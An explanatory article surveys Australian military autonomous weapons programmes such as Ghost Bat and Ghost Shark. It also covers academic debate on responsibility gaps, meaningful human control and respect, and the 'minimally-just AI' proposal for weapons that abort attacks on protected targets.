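# Australian academic research on ethics and trust in military autonomous systems

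## Military autonomous systems and the Australian institutions that study them

A military autonomous system is a machine or software that carries out part of a military task without a person directing every step. Examples include a drone that flies its own route, a program that picks out vehicles in aerial video, and a missile that searches for its own target. Autonomous weapon systems are the subset that, once a person activates them, use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action.

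Since the late 2000s, researchers at Australian universities have studied who is responsible for what military autonomous systems do, how people keep control of them, and when it makes sense to rely on them. The Australian Department of Defence has paid for much of this work, and more recently so has DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some of the best-known Australian academics in the field have instead campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons.

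### From remote control to independent targeting

"Autonomous" is a better description of functions than of whole machines. An aircraft may steer itself but still need permission to fire, so the useful question is which jobs the machine does and which a person does.

Under remote control the person does nearly all of them. A soldier drives a bomb-disposal robot from a handset, watching through its camera.

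With more autonomy, the machine controls its own movement while a person decides whether to attack. The Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing builds in Australia, worked this way in the test where it dropped its first bomb. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) describes how the aircraft launched by itself and manoeuvred to a release point that kept it away from simulated threats. It bombed a designated ground target only after a Boeing operator at a ground station had authorised the attack.

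Software can also influence the choice of target. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as possible targets, while a person formally decides. Athena AI, an Australian product, analyses images with computer vision and shows the results to the user on a screen, according to a promotional article in Defence Connect. Even when the weapon is an ordinary one under manual control, the software has shaped what the person sees before deciding.

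Some weapons go further and fire by themselves under supervision. In automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on Australian warships, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it. The crew can switch it off but has no time to think about each burst. Other weapons have no supervisor. A modern sea mine explodes when its sensors detect the magnetic field or noise of a passing ship, by which time the people who laid it may be hundreds of kilometres away. Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon system includes sea mines, which are old technology and need no AI, so the definition doesn't single out something new.

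In military writing, a human "in the loop" must approve each attack, one "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" can do neither. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus that teaches officer cadets, doubts that putting a human in the loop solves much. In *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, he told Powell that it requires a reliable communications link to the weapon, and that anyone who has such a link might as well use a remotely piloted system.

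This seems right for a weapon designed to work where the enemy jams radio signals, but less convincing for the Ghost Bat. In 2025 one operator aboard a radar aircraft controlled two Ghost Bats at once, the air force chief said on 9 December in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). One person would struggle to fly two remotely piloted jets. Autonomy in flight can therefore save labour even where a person approves every shot.

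Baker also told Powell that designers mostly build autonomous weapons that do not learn from their engagements, because learning in the field would be far too risky. The weapon a commander tests before a mission should therefore be the same as the one sent on it.

### What Australia is building

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is a "collaborative combat aircraft", meant to fly alongside crewed ones. By February 2026, the Royal Australian Air Force was testing eight early models and awaiting three of the improved Block 2 version, ordered in 2024 (Arthur, *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, 2026). In December 2025 the government committed about A$1.4 billion to make the aircraft operational (Australian Department of Defence, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025). An order with Boeing worth A$754 million covers six more Block 2 aircraft and the first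 Block 3, which has an internal weapons bay. This puts the air force on course for ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028.

The announcement came a day after a missile trial on 8 December 2025 at the Woomera range in South Australia. A crewed Super Hornet fighter supplied targeting data on a jet-powered target drone. A custodian aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, had custody of the uncrewed Ghost Bat and authorised it to fire. The Ghost Bat launched an air-to-air missile and destroyed the target. The trial tested teamwork under human authority, not a machine's ability to choose its own target.

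Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said at the December press conference that the aim is at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, with each Ghost Bat costing a tenth as much as a crewed one. A crew may supervise six aircraft less closely than it would supervise one.

Ghost Shark is an extra-large uncrewed submarine from Anduril Australia, the local arm of an American defence firm. The government had already spent about A$140 million on its development when it signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract in September 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The contract covers "dozens" of vehicles for surveillance and strike. Ministers said on 10 September that they were keeping the exact number secret, and Conroy called the programme "a lethal,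 autonomous capability" for the Navy (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Sydney*, 2025). They promised the first production vehicle for January 2026. By October the vehicles were coming off the line at an increasing rate, Conroy said in a ministerial statement reproduced in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026).

Officials said little about Ghost Shark's payloads until 19 October 2026, when they showed some of them at Anduril's Sydney factory. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, reported that these included sea mines, a container of supplies and a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions, which are small flying weapons that can circle an area before diving on a target.

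Human control is harder to arrange for Ghost Shark than for the Ghost Bat. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so a submarine operating stealthily and far from home cannot easily contact a person for permission. The arrangement at Woomera, where a person in a nearby aircraft gave permission, does not obviously transfer to it. Perhaps crews will approve targets before launch, or the vehicle will surface to make contact. Ministers have declined to discuss how the Navy will use it, and outsiders cannot tell how much of an attack it would carry out alone.

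The two programmes are part of a much larger plan. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports that the government intends to spend A$12–15 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems over the decade to 2035–36, including up to A$8.1 billion for aircraft, A$4.5 billion for maritime systems and A$2.4 billion for land systems. The October statement gives a figure of up to A$5.8 billion for undersea systems alone, more than Open Forum's figure for all maritime systems. The two figures presumably count different things, so adding them would be misleading.

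### Control, trust and the law

Much of the Australian research relies on a few key terms, including meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a use of force enough to be answerable for it. Nearly everyone in the debate supports this requirement, but they disagree about what it demands, which partly explains the broad support. It might mean approving each target or setting limits on when and where a weapon can operate on its own.

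Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when its failure would do harm. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify that reliance, whether or not anyone trusts the system. Soldiers may refuse to use a reliable robot because it looks odd, or rely on an unreliable one because it has a good interface. A programme that aims to "build trust" may therefore improve the system itself or only make people more willing to use it.

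Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. For example, if a program marks a truck as hostile and a tired operator confirms the label after a glance, the human in the loop has contributed very little. Powell reports Baker's view that nobody really knows whether a human in the loop would improve outcomes or just pass the machine's suggestions along. Baker also considers talk of "ethical" autonomous weapons misguided, because the commander or operator decides what is ethically appropriate, and what matters is whether the weapon acts in line with that decision.

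International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, sets the standard for such decisions. The main modern treaty setting out this law for wars between states is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Australia has ratified. Three of its rules are most relevant to these decisions.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. People who are surrendering are also protected, but a sensor that can recognise a rifle may not be able to recognise that the man holding it is trying to surrender.

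Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law provides no formula for comparing the two. For example, the military value of a bridge depends on what the commander plans to do next, and an autonomous weapon may not have that information.

The rules on precautions in attack require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil when they cannot communicate with the weapon.

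Australia, like the United States and Russia, opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons on the ground that existing law is enough. This position relies heavily on existing law and on someone being able to show afterwards that a weapon's users followed it. Glen Schafer, former head of a defence-funded research centre on autonomy, told Powell that designers can make systems "discoverable", with an unbroken record of every data point and every decision. Such a record would greatly help an investigator trace what led to what, but it would not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

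### The centre that joined firms, universities and Defence

Schafer used to work for the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, or TAS centre. The government announced it on 18 December 2017 with A$50 million over seven years, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017). Its founding members were the arms company BAE Systems Australia, the defence technology firm DefendTex, RMIT University in Melbourne and the Department of Defence.

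The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the department's research arm, represented Defence in the centre. DSTG helped to develop Ghost Shark and works on its payloads, so it has helped both to build autonomous systems and to steer research on trust in them. A national strategy launched in August 2026 points to even closer ties. It lists autonomous systems, artificial intelligence and undersea warfare among six priorities, and Chief Defence Scientist Tanya Monro wants "real capability challenges" to shape research programmes from the outset, as Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence IS&T Strategy 2026 launched* (2026) reported.

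Companies led the centre's first projects, with BAE Systems working on land, Thales at sea, and Lockheed Martin in air and space, and universities joined under them. Australian Defence Magazine's list of participants includes Melbourne, Adelaide, Sydney, Flinders, Griffith, the Australian National University (ANU), the University of New South Wales (UNSW), and what must be the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), though its name is garbled. Much of the work was engineering. Griffith, for instance, took on a framework for designing and testing complex autonomous systems and a platform for commanding uncrewed ones. The centre also funded a A$9 million programme on ethics and law.

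According to Defence Connect, the centre had delivered 23 projects by about 2024, along with a toolkit for responsible AI in defence and a code of practice for autonomous vessels. Schafer argued there that without trust a new technology lacks the "social licence" it needs for users to accept it. He also complained that the industry had no settled way to assure and accredit such machines. The centre's work covered both users' trust in the machines and whether the machines deserved it.

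The centre has since closed. Under the rules in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *DST Defence CRC*, such centres could run for five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three. The seven years of funding would have ended around the start of 2025. Powell, writing in 2026, calls the centre disbanded, so it closed sometime between 2024 and 2026. A single successor is hard to identify. The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a newer Defence agency whose first project was Ghost Shark, now does some of the work of bringing firms and government scientists together. The toolkit and the code were meant to outlast the centre, and the ethicists have found other funders.

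### Ethicists inside the officer academy

Many of those ethicists work at UNSW Canberra, which is inside the Australian Defence Force Academy, where the university awards the degrees and the military trains the officers. Researchers there can ask future officers directly how they think about killing by machine, but they depend on the goodwill of an institution with a strong interest in the answer.

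An earlier group on the campus, Values in Defence and Security Technology, promoted this closeness as a strength. Jai Galliott, a former naval officer, led it. The group used value-sensitive design, which means working out what users and the public care about and building that into a technology during its design. UNSW advertised a team of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with security clearances. It listed a $1 million study of the ethics and law of American military drone development, and a multi-million-dollar programme to embed ethics and law in the design of future autonomous weapons.

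It also listed "limiting negative PR" among the benefits to clients. Ethics in that sense is partly a service that helps a product win acceptance, but attracting less bad press does not make a weapon behave better. This does not make the group's research wrong, but it is a good reason to check what question the client paid the group to answer.

A second group at UNSW Canberra, the International Ethics Research Group, came from philosophy and international relations. Baker and Ned Dobos, a philosopher of war, led it. Baker now directs the Military Ethics Research Lab and Innovation Network (MERLIN), which opened in November 2023, and Dobos and Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken are its associate directors. MERLIN is the present centre of military ethics on the campus, but it is not simply the older values group renamed. The value-sensitive design work still has its own UNSW page, *Shaping technology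 around the human experience*, which uses much the same wording as before, including the wording about PR.

MERLIN focuses instead on how people in uniform actually make decisions. Its founders set up the laboratory because they thought military ethics had plenty of theory but too little evidence on this question. UNSW's *MERLIN* page lists current and planned projects, including ones on the effect of thermal imaging on ethical decisions and the effect of "death symbols". The laboratory's network includes West Point, Sandhurst, the US Naval Academy and a researcher at the International Committee of the Red Cross. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues have run studies of AI decision-support systems and presented them at a Defence workshop covered by The Forge. Baker leads a DARPA contract on measuring ethical difficulty.

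Universities with looser ties to the military have also contributed. Researchers from ANU and Charles Sturt University joined the same workshop. The University of Adelaide has a research unit on military law and ethics. The University of Queensland was a possible partner when the TAS centre began and later became a base for the legal research. Monash University, in Melbourne, is not on the centre's founding list, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow works there, and he published an argument about responsibility for autonomous weapons ten years before the centre existed.

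## Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody would be responsible, and the replies

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He considered the people who programmed the weapon, the officer who sent it and the weapon itself. He concluded that blaming the programmers or the officer would be unfair and that blaming the weapon would make no sense. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on learning machines.

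### The argument

Sparrow's reasoning has five steps.

1. A just way of fighting requires that someone can answer for each death.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills unjustly, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer and the commander did not control the weapon's choice, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for it.
4. Nobody can punish a machine in any real sense, so the machine cannot be responsible either.
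5. It is therefore wrong to send such weapons to war.

The first premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with conduct during a war. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to an enemy that someone answers for killing him, and that if nobody does, we have treated him like vermin. The enemy's family is also entitled to know who killed him and why. Responsibility matters in practice too, because courts cannot enforce rules against war crimes if they can never identify a criminal.

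Sparrow accepts that some deaths in every war are accidents and nobody's fault. He objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, so his objection also applies to some weapons that contain no computer.

Sparrow's argument assumes a highly autonomous machine, with internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, which it can revise as it learns from experience. Its actions would be hard to predict but not random, because it would have reasons for them. In Sparrow's view, a missile that finds its own way to a target after launch raises no new ethical question. He took no position on whether anyone could build the machine he described, but pointed to writers such as Ray Kurzweil who expected machines to match or exceed human abilities.

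Such a machine would fall between a tool and a person. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes real choices that his commander does not fully control but is too young to understand what he has done or why anyone would punish him for it. Sparrow expected robot weapons to reach this middle ground and stay there for the foreseeable future. Most have probably not reached it yet. If Baker is right that designers mostly avoid weapons that learn in the field, today's weapons are much more like missiles than child soldiers.

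### One attack and three candidates

In Sparrow's own example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the bombing was not a mistake, and that the machine understood the situation and killed them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden.

A loitering weapon could do the same. Suppose a major launches one to circle over a valley for an hour and attack enemy infantry. Twenty soldiers put their rifles on the ground and walk into the open with their hands up. The software correctly classifies them as surrendering, but the weapon still dives on them.

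If the programmers were careless, they are to blame and there is no gap in responsibility. But if they tested the weapon thoroughly and warned the army in writing that the weapon might sometimes attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk when it used the weapon. If the weapon also learned from earlier missions, its choice may owe as much to those missions as to the original code, and blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

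The major seems a better candidate, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this rule for existing weapons that sometimes go astray, but rejects it for weapons that really choose. This weapon's orders influenced its action but did not determine it, so a court that convicted the major of killing twenty prisoners would be punishing her for a decision she did not make.

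That leaves the weapon, which blew itself up in the attack. Even if it had survived, dismantling it would not be punishment unless it could suffer in a way we took seriously. Sparrow adds that a machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk of death. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step and defends punishing the robot.

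Sparrow agreed that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubted that the requirement would last. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam communications, and a country that requires approval may lose to one that doesn't. He also noted that approval might not be enough. If a fighter pilot shoots at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's. Decision-support systems now raise the same question in many settings besides the cockpit.

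Sparrow admits that an army can avoid his conclusion by declaring the commanding officer responsible. But he says that this would be unfair to the officer, and that using the weapon therefore wrongs either the people it kills or the officer who sent it.

### Can a commander accept the risk?

Baker (2022), in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, set science fiction aside and compared autonomous weapons with mercenaries and military dogs, as he had in *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021). The dog is the more useful comparison for responsibility, because a mercenary can stand trial. A patrol dog learns, wants things and occasionally bites the wrong person. When it does, nobody prosecutes the dog, but the handler is responsible for releasing it there and the army for how it was trained. If people remain responsible for what a dog does even though it has a mind of its own, it is hard to see why they would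 not be responsible for a weapon that has no mind.

In this form the reply seriously weakens the claim that anything between a tool and a person creates a responsibility gap. Even the example of the child soldier partly supports the reply, since most people would blame the warlord who armed the child for the killings as well as for the recruitment. But a dog can't kill twenty people at once, and its handler usually stands nearby and can call it off, so the comparison gives little reassurance about a weapon that nobody can recall.

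Whether the major can accept responsibility for something nobody could predict depends on what "predict" means. She could not have known that the weapon would kill these twenty men. But she may well have known that it sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, or that nobody had tested how it responds to them. If she knew either, she risked other people's lives, and it is ordinary to blame someone for that.

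Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, argues that leaders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. He therefore doubts that there is a gap in moral responsibility, but accepts that there may be a legal one.

The case is harder when careful testing found no problem, the major followed every instruction, and the weapon behaved in a way nobody had imagined. She can still accept responsibility, as a ship's captain does when the ship runs aground while he is asleep. She can report what happened, face the inquiry and lose her command. Imposing those consequences is fairer if she agreed to them beforehand, although an officer under orders may have little freedom to refuse. She cannot make herself guilty of murder by agreeing in advance, because guilt depends on what she knew and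 intended.

This may be enough for Sparrow's premise, which requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". His allowance for accidents also creates a problem for his argument. If the weapon often kills surrendering soldiers, the army will find out, and anyone who keeps using it is culpable. If it almost never does, the deaths look like the blameless accidents he tolerates. To show that nobody is responsible, he needs the weapon's choice to relieve the major of responsibility in the way that another adult's free choice would.

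Sparrow partly conceded the point in *Robots and Respect* (2016), writing that the argument about responsibility probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than he was assuming in that paper. Some weapons in development seemed to him to have no agency, and so arguably just carried out their users' intentions. The political philosopher Leveringhaus also finds that some of the main ethical arguments, including the one about responsibility gaps, fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones. Leveringhaus sees the present problem as the weapons' lack of predictability, which lawyers have their own reasons to require.

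### Designers and governments

Jai Galliott, who led the values group at UNSW Canberra, thinks the responsibility gap argument excuses designers too easily. He set out his position in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge 2021), an exchange with John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney.

Galliott starts from Forge's idea of a weapon's primary purpose, which is what its designer made it to do. A rifle's primary purpose is to kill or injure, even if a soldier can put a flower in the barrel. Galliott argues that if a machine designed to kill then kills innocent people, its designer keeps some of the responsibility, perhaps along with whoever put it into use. This holds even if the machine malfunctions or an army misuses it, because designers know that both can happen.

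He also wants companies and their designers to take responsibility in advance for preventing harm, because they have the money and expertise to anticipate what a learning system might do. Since companies sometimes put profit before morality, governments should share the duty, perhaps through stronger Article 36 reviews, the legal checks that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. He suggests that weapons could also keep digital records that make it easier to hold their designers to account.

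This seems right about the valley if the company had never considered surrender, but it is less convincing if the company did everything Galliott asks. If everyone who had a duty to prevent harm fulfilled it, we cannot use that duty to identify anyone to blame. The appeal to malfunctions that are possible in theory is also too broad, since it would apply to almost any machine.

Forge answers that designers are responsible for providing a means to kill, but not automatically for every killing. Paul Mauser designed a rifle in 1898 that German death squads used in the Soviet Union more than forty years later, and Forge does not think Mauser can be blamed for those massacres. He concludes that nobody should design weapons at all, because a design lasts for decades and its designer cannot control who uses it. Galliott concludes nearly the opposite, that conscientious designers should stay involved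 so that less scrupulous ones don't take their place. Both accept that designers bear responsibility, and they disagree mostly about whether anyone should design weapons.

### Joint responsibility

Miller's main proposal is to treat responsibility as joint instead of looking for one culprit. On his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does a part, believing that together they will achieve an end they share. In his example of a drone strike on a man planting a bomb, a soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds that each is responsible for his or her own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death, and that this responsibility does not shrink as the group grows.

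In the valley, the group would include the major, the analysts who chose the area and the operator who launched the weapon. The officials who approved the weapon and the engineers who built it could also belong, if they had the relevant information. Schieman, who also treats war as a collective activity, finds a responsibility gap frightening, but finds it even more frightening that many of us might share the blame for killings by machines that act on our behalf.

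However, these people shared the aim of attacking enemy infantry who were still fighting. None of them intended to kill prisoners, so the joint action does not by itself make them responsible for those deaths. Miller has to rely on what each of them knew or should have known. Joint responsibility is a good way to distribute blame across an organisation, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy if everyone took proper care.

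Miller replies that an army can assign the responsibility to particular posts. It can give whoever holds them a duty to make sure that a weapon does not attack surrendering soldiers, and set penalties for failure. In some cases he would also make the military unit itself criminally liable, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates. Some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow remains if the post-holder did nothing wrong, but the punishment is less unfair to someone who knew the terms when they took the job.

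Miller would still prohibit autonomous weapons that a human cannot override after activation, and finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design one. One possible reason is that a submarine such as Ghost Shark may be unable to receive an order to stop while it is hiding. He accepts some weapons that a person supervises, including ones that fight off so many attackers that nobody can check each target. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, he pointed out that a weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission.

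Miller's most difficult case is a single attacker near civilians, when the operator has no time to make an informed decision. The operator can physically press the override but has no good basis for doing so. Miller thinks that even this weapon might be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of people. It is hard to see how much the override adds here, and this weapon seems to differ little from the ones he would ban.

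Others have considered whether an institution can itself be responsible. Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility do not include the army as a whole. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024), of the Australian National University, compares the moral agency of human beings, institutions and machines. If an army can be a moral agent, it can owe an explanation and compensation even when no individual member deserves punishment.

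*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that any responsibility gap comes from the choices institutions make, not from autonomy. Artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles had already moved people further from those they killed, and in the chapter's view AI continues this trend without changing who must answer for the killing. This is probably true of the weapons armies have now, but it is little help to a victim's family if an institution has already fielded a weapon whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

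### The argument from respect

By 2016 Sparrow also had an argument that did not depend on there being nobody to blame. He granted that in some settings, such as fighting between aircraft or submarines, autonomous weapons might reliably tell military from civilian targets, and might even do it better than people, but he wanted to explain why using them could still be wrong.

Sparrow began with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat the people we attack as people. If a robot decides whom to kill, no human being seems to stand in that relationship to the victim. But he saw that we can often think of the robot as a tool, and then the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer may not know whom she is killing, but the same is true of someone who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

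So Sparrow appealed to convention, saying that what counts as respect depends partly on what people generally understand it to be. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Sparrow argued that most people feel that sending a robot to kill expresses similar contempt, and cited a public opinion survey. If so, the major would wrong the soldiers in the valley even if they were still armed and fighting and she took full responsibility for the attack. He thought this was enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons as evil in themselves.

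The main objection is that convention is a weak foundation, because the wrong would disappear if people got used to killer robots. Sparrow admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". Respect for a widely shared feeling must also be weighed against respect for people's lives. Suppose an infantry assault on a village would kill fifteen civilians and an autonomous weapon would kill five. Sending the infantry because the public finds robots repugnant would kill ten more civilians, which is hard to reconcile with respect for them.

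Sparrow replies that we can demand perfect conduct from human soldiers because they can choose not to deliberately attack civilians or use excessive force. He argues that a lower death toll justifies the robot only if the number of deaths is all that matters. Even if the villagers say they prefer the robot, he is not persuaded, because they are choosing between two threats they never asked for. His reply is good where the infantry would kill through cruelty or carelessness, but much less persuasive about accidents that careful soldiers would also cause.

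Baker makes a different criticism in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control. Outsiders could not then tell whether a machine or a person had chosen to kill, so the violation of dignity would usually be invisible. Baker concedes that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who never gets caught, but he finds it an odd basis for the laws of war, which deal almost exclusively with physical harm. He also notes that China's written submissions to the UN talks included essentially all the standard objections except dignity, which suggests that the convention may not be universal.

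Sparrow relies on the rule about corpses, which is a counterexample to Baker's account of the law. The point about invisibility is a bigger problem for a treaty, because inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on a software setting.

Sparrow's later paper *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The change of scope matters because a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply if a headquarters let software choose the targets while human pilots fired every shot.

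## A proposal for weapons that refuse protected targets

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Jai Galliott of UNSW Canberra and Jason Scholz, an engineer at DSTG who was then chief scientist of the TAS centre, proposed building a safety check into the weapon itself. The weapon would only have to recognise a short list of things it must not attack, such as a building marked with a red cross or a surrendering soldier, and then abort. It would not need to reason about ethics, and the check would work whether a person or a program had chosen the target. Galliott and Scholz called this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI.

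Many of the disasters the proposal is meant to prevent involve ordinary weapons that people aim. Its examples include a missile that strikes a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. In October 2015, American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, cite that attack as a sign that giving armies the coordinates of protected places is not enough.

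### MinAI and MaxAI

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI, which would weigh every moral consideration relevant to an attack. They regard the "ethical governor" designed by American roboticist Ronald Arkin as the most advanced prototype of MaxAI. When a robot's tactical program selects a lethal action, Arkin's software checks it against formal rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. To do this fully, the software has to judge proportionality, which Galliott and Scholz expect to be difficult.

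MinAI needs much less interpretation, because its constraints are few and hard-coded. It can only call off an attack that somebody else has ordered, whereas MaxAI could conclude that an attack is morally obligatory and carry it out, even if its engineers had never foreseen the need. If MinAI fails to detect a hospital, the result is the same as if the weapon had no detector. In the valley example, a working veto would have ended the attack as soon as the weapon recognised the surrender.

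Galliott and Scholz conclude that developing MinAI is a moral duty, while MaxAI is at best optional and might be unethical. Part of their case was that MaxAI was a distant prospect and might need more computing power than a small, disposable weapon could carry. This part is weaker now because AI has improved so much since 2018. Their point that MinAI can only call off attacks does not depend on how good AI gets.

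### Sensor, classifier and veto

A targeting team first selects a target and sends its details to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its sensors examine the area it is about to hit. A classifier, software that sorts what the sensors detect into categories, checks for protected symbols, signs of surrender and people no longer able to fight. The weapon could also carry the coordinates of hospitals, schools and religious sites. If the weapon detects something protected that the targeting team did not expect, it abandons the order, switches to a preset failsafe and keeps a log for later review.

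Many of today's weapons could not carry out the first step. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for its own target, attacks an object that meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. A painted red cross would barely change any of these. Hinck and colleagues, who work at German military institutions in Hamburg, picture two nearly identical British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Only small painted emblems mark the medics' vehicle, and a low-resolution camera could easily miss them.

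The proposed remedy is an emblem that weapons can detect by radio. A hospital would broadcast its position and a secure code. The weapon would check both against a database, send a signal to the hospital and break off its attack when an electronic tag there responded. This could give up to 30 seconds' warning before a missile arrived. However, the system would require new equipment on both sides, and an enemy could jam the signal.

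The failsafe is difficult to design because a bomb that aborts its attack still has to land somewhere. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a missile could destroy itself or steer out of the protected zone. A drone can fly away, but a bomb a few seconds from the ground in a crowded city may have no safe option.

Because the veto applies only to "unexpected" emblems, the people who plan an attack can override it before launch. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy, usually after they have ignored a warning. If the targeting team knows about the red cross and has decided that the attack is lawful, the weapon doesn't react to the emblem. This lets an army strike a building it believes is falsely marked, but MinAI protects against ignorance much better than against malice, because an officer who wants to bomb a hospital can list its emblem as expected.

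Another option is to leave the final decision with a person during the attack. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, proposed software that recognises protected symbols and alerts the operator or the chain of command. Hinck and colleagues would let a drone either refuse automatically or ask its operator for confirmation. An alert lets someone correct the classifier's mistakes, but it requires a working communications link and a person with time to check it.

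### What the error rates would mean

As an illustration, suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are mistakenly aimed at protected objects. Each weapon has a detector that catches 90% of the mistaken attacks and wrongly halts 5% of the lawful ones. The detectors prevent 18 wrongful strikes and miss 2. They also halt 49 of the 980 lawful attacks, so only 18 of their 67 halts, or 27%, are correct.

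The balance depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of attacks aimed at protected objects. If that share is *p*, the proportion of halts that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The same detector gives very different results in armies that make mistakes at different rates:

| Protected objects per 1,000 attacks | Wrongful strikes prevented | Wrongful strikes missed | Lawful attacks halted | Halts that are correct |
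|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |

The detector would be right in most of the cases where it halted an attack only if more than about 53 attacks in 1,000 were aimed at protected objects. In an army that chooses its targets carefully, it would halt about 28 lawful attacks for each wrongful strike it prevented, while in a careless army it would halt one lawful attack for every two wrongful strikes. Unfortunately, the careful army is probably more likely to install the detector.

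How much this matters depends on the consequences of a halt. If a drone can circle while someone checks the picture, 49 false halts may cause delays of only a few minutes each, but a single false halt could lead to several deaths if the attack was meant to rescue a platoon under fire.

Engineers could set the detector to require stronger evidence before it halts an attack. It might then wrongly halt only 1% of lawful attacks but catch only 70% of protected objects. With 20 protected objects per 1,000 attacks, the army would lose about 10 lawful attacks instead of 49, but it would strike 6 protected objects instead of 2. People have to weigh these outcomes when they set the threshold, so MinAI does not avoid moral weighing altogether. That is probably still better than leaving it to the weapon, because people can take their time and others can check their reasoning.

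A single pair of error rates would also be misleading, because reliability depends on conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of rifles, which jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. Similarly, a detector that works well on a clear day may do badly in smoke or at night. Training data are a further problem. An article in Just Security points out that targeting systems are trained mainly to detect threats, and much of the available battlefield data shows combat and lawful targets. A classifier trained on thousands of images of tanks and few of ambulances will probably be worse at recognising ambulances.

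### From the concept to a working system

Galliott and Scholz's 2018 paper is conceptual and reports no trial of MinAI, and Hinck and colleagues report no trial of their emblem. The closest thing to a working version is Athena AI, Australian targeting software that warns an operator about protected people and objects instead of stopping a weapon. Its developers built on MinAI's ethical foundations from 2018, according to Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which gives no error rates for the software.

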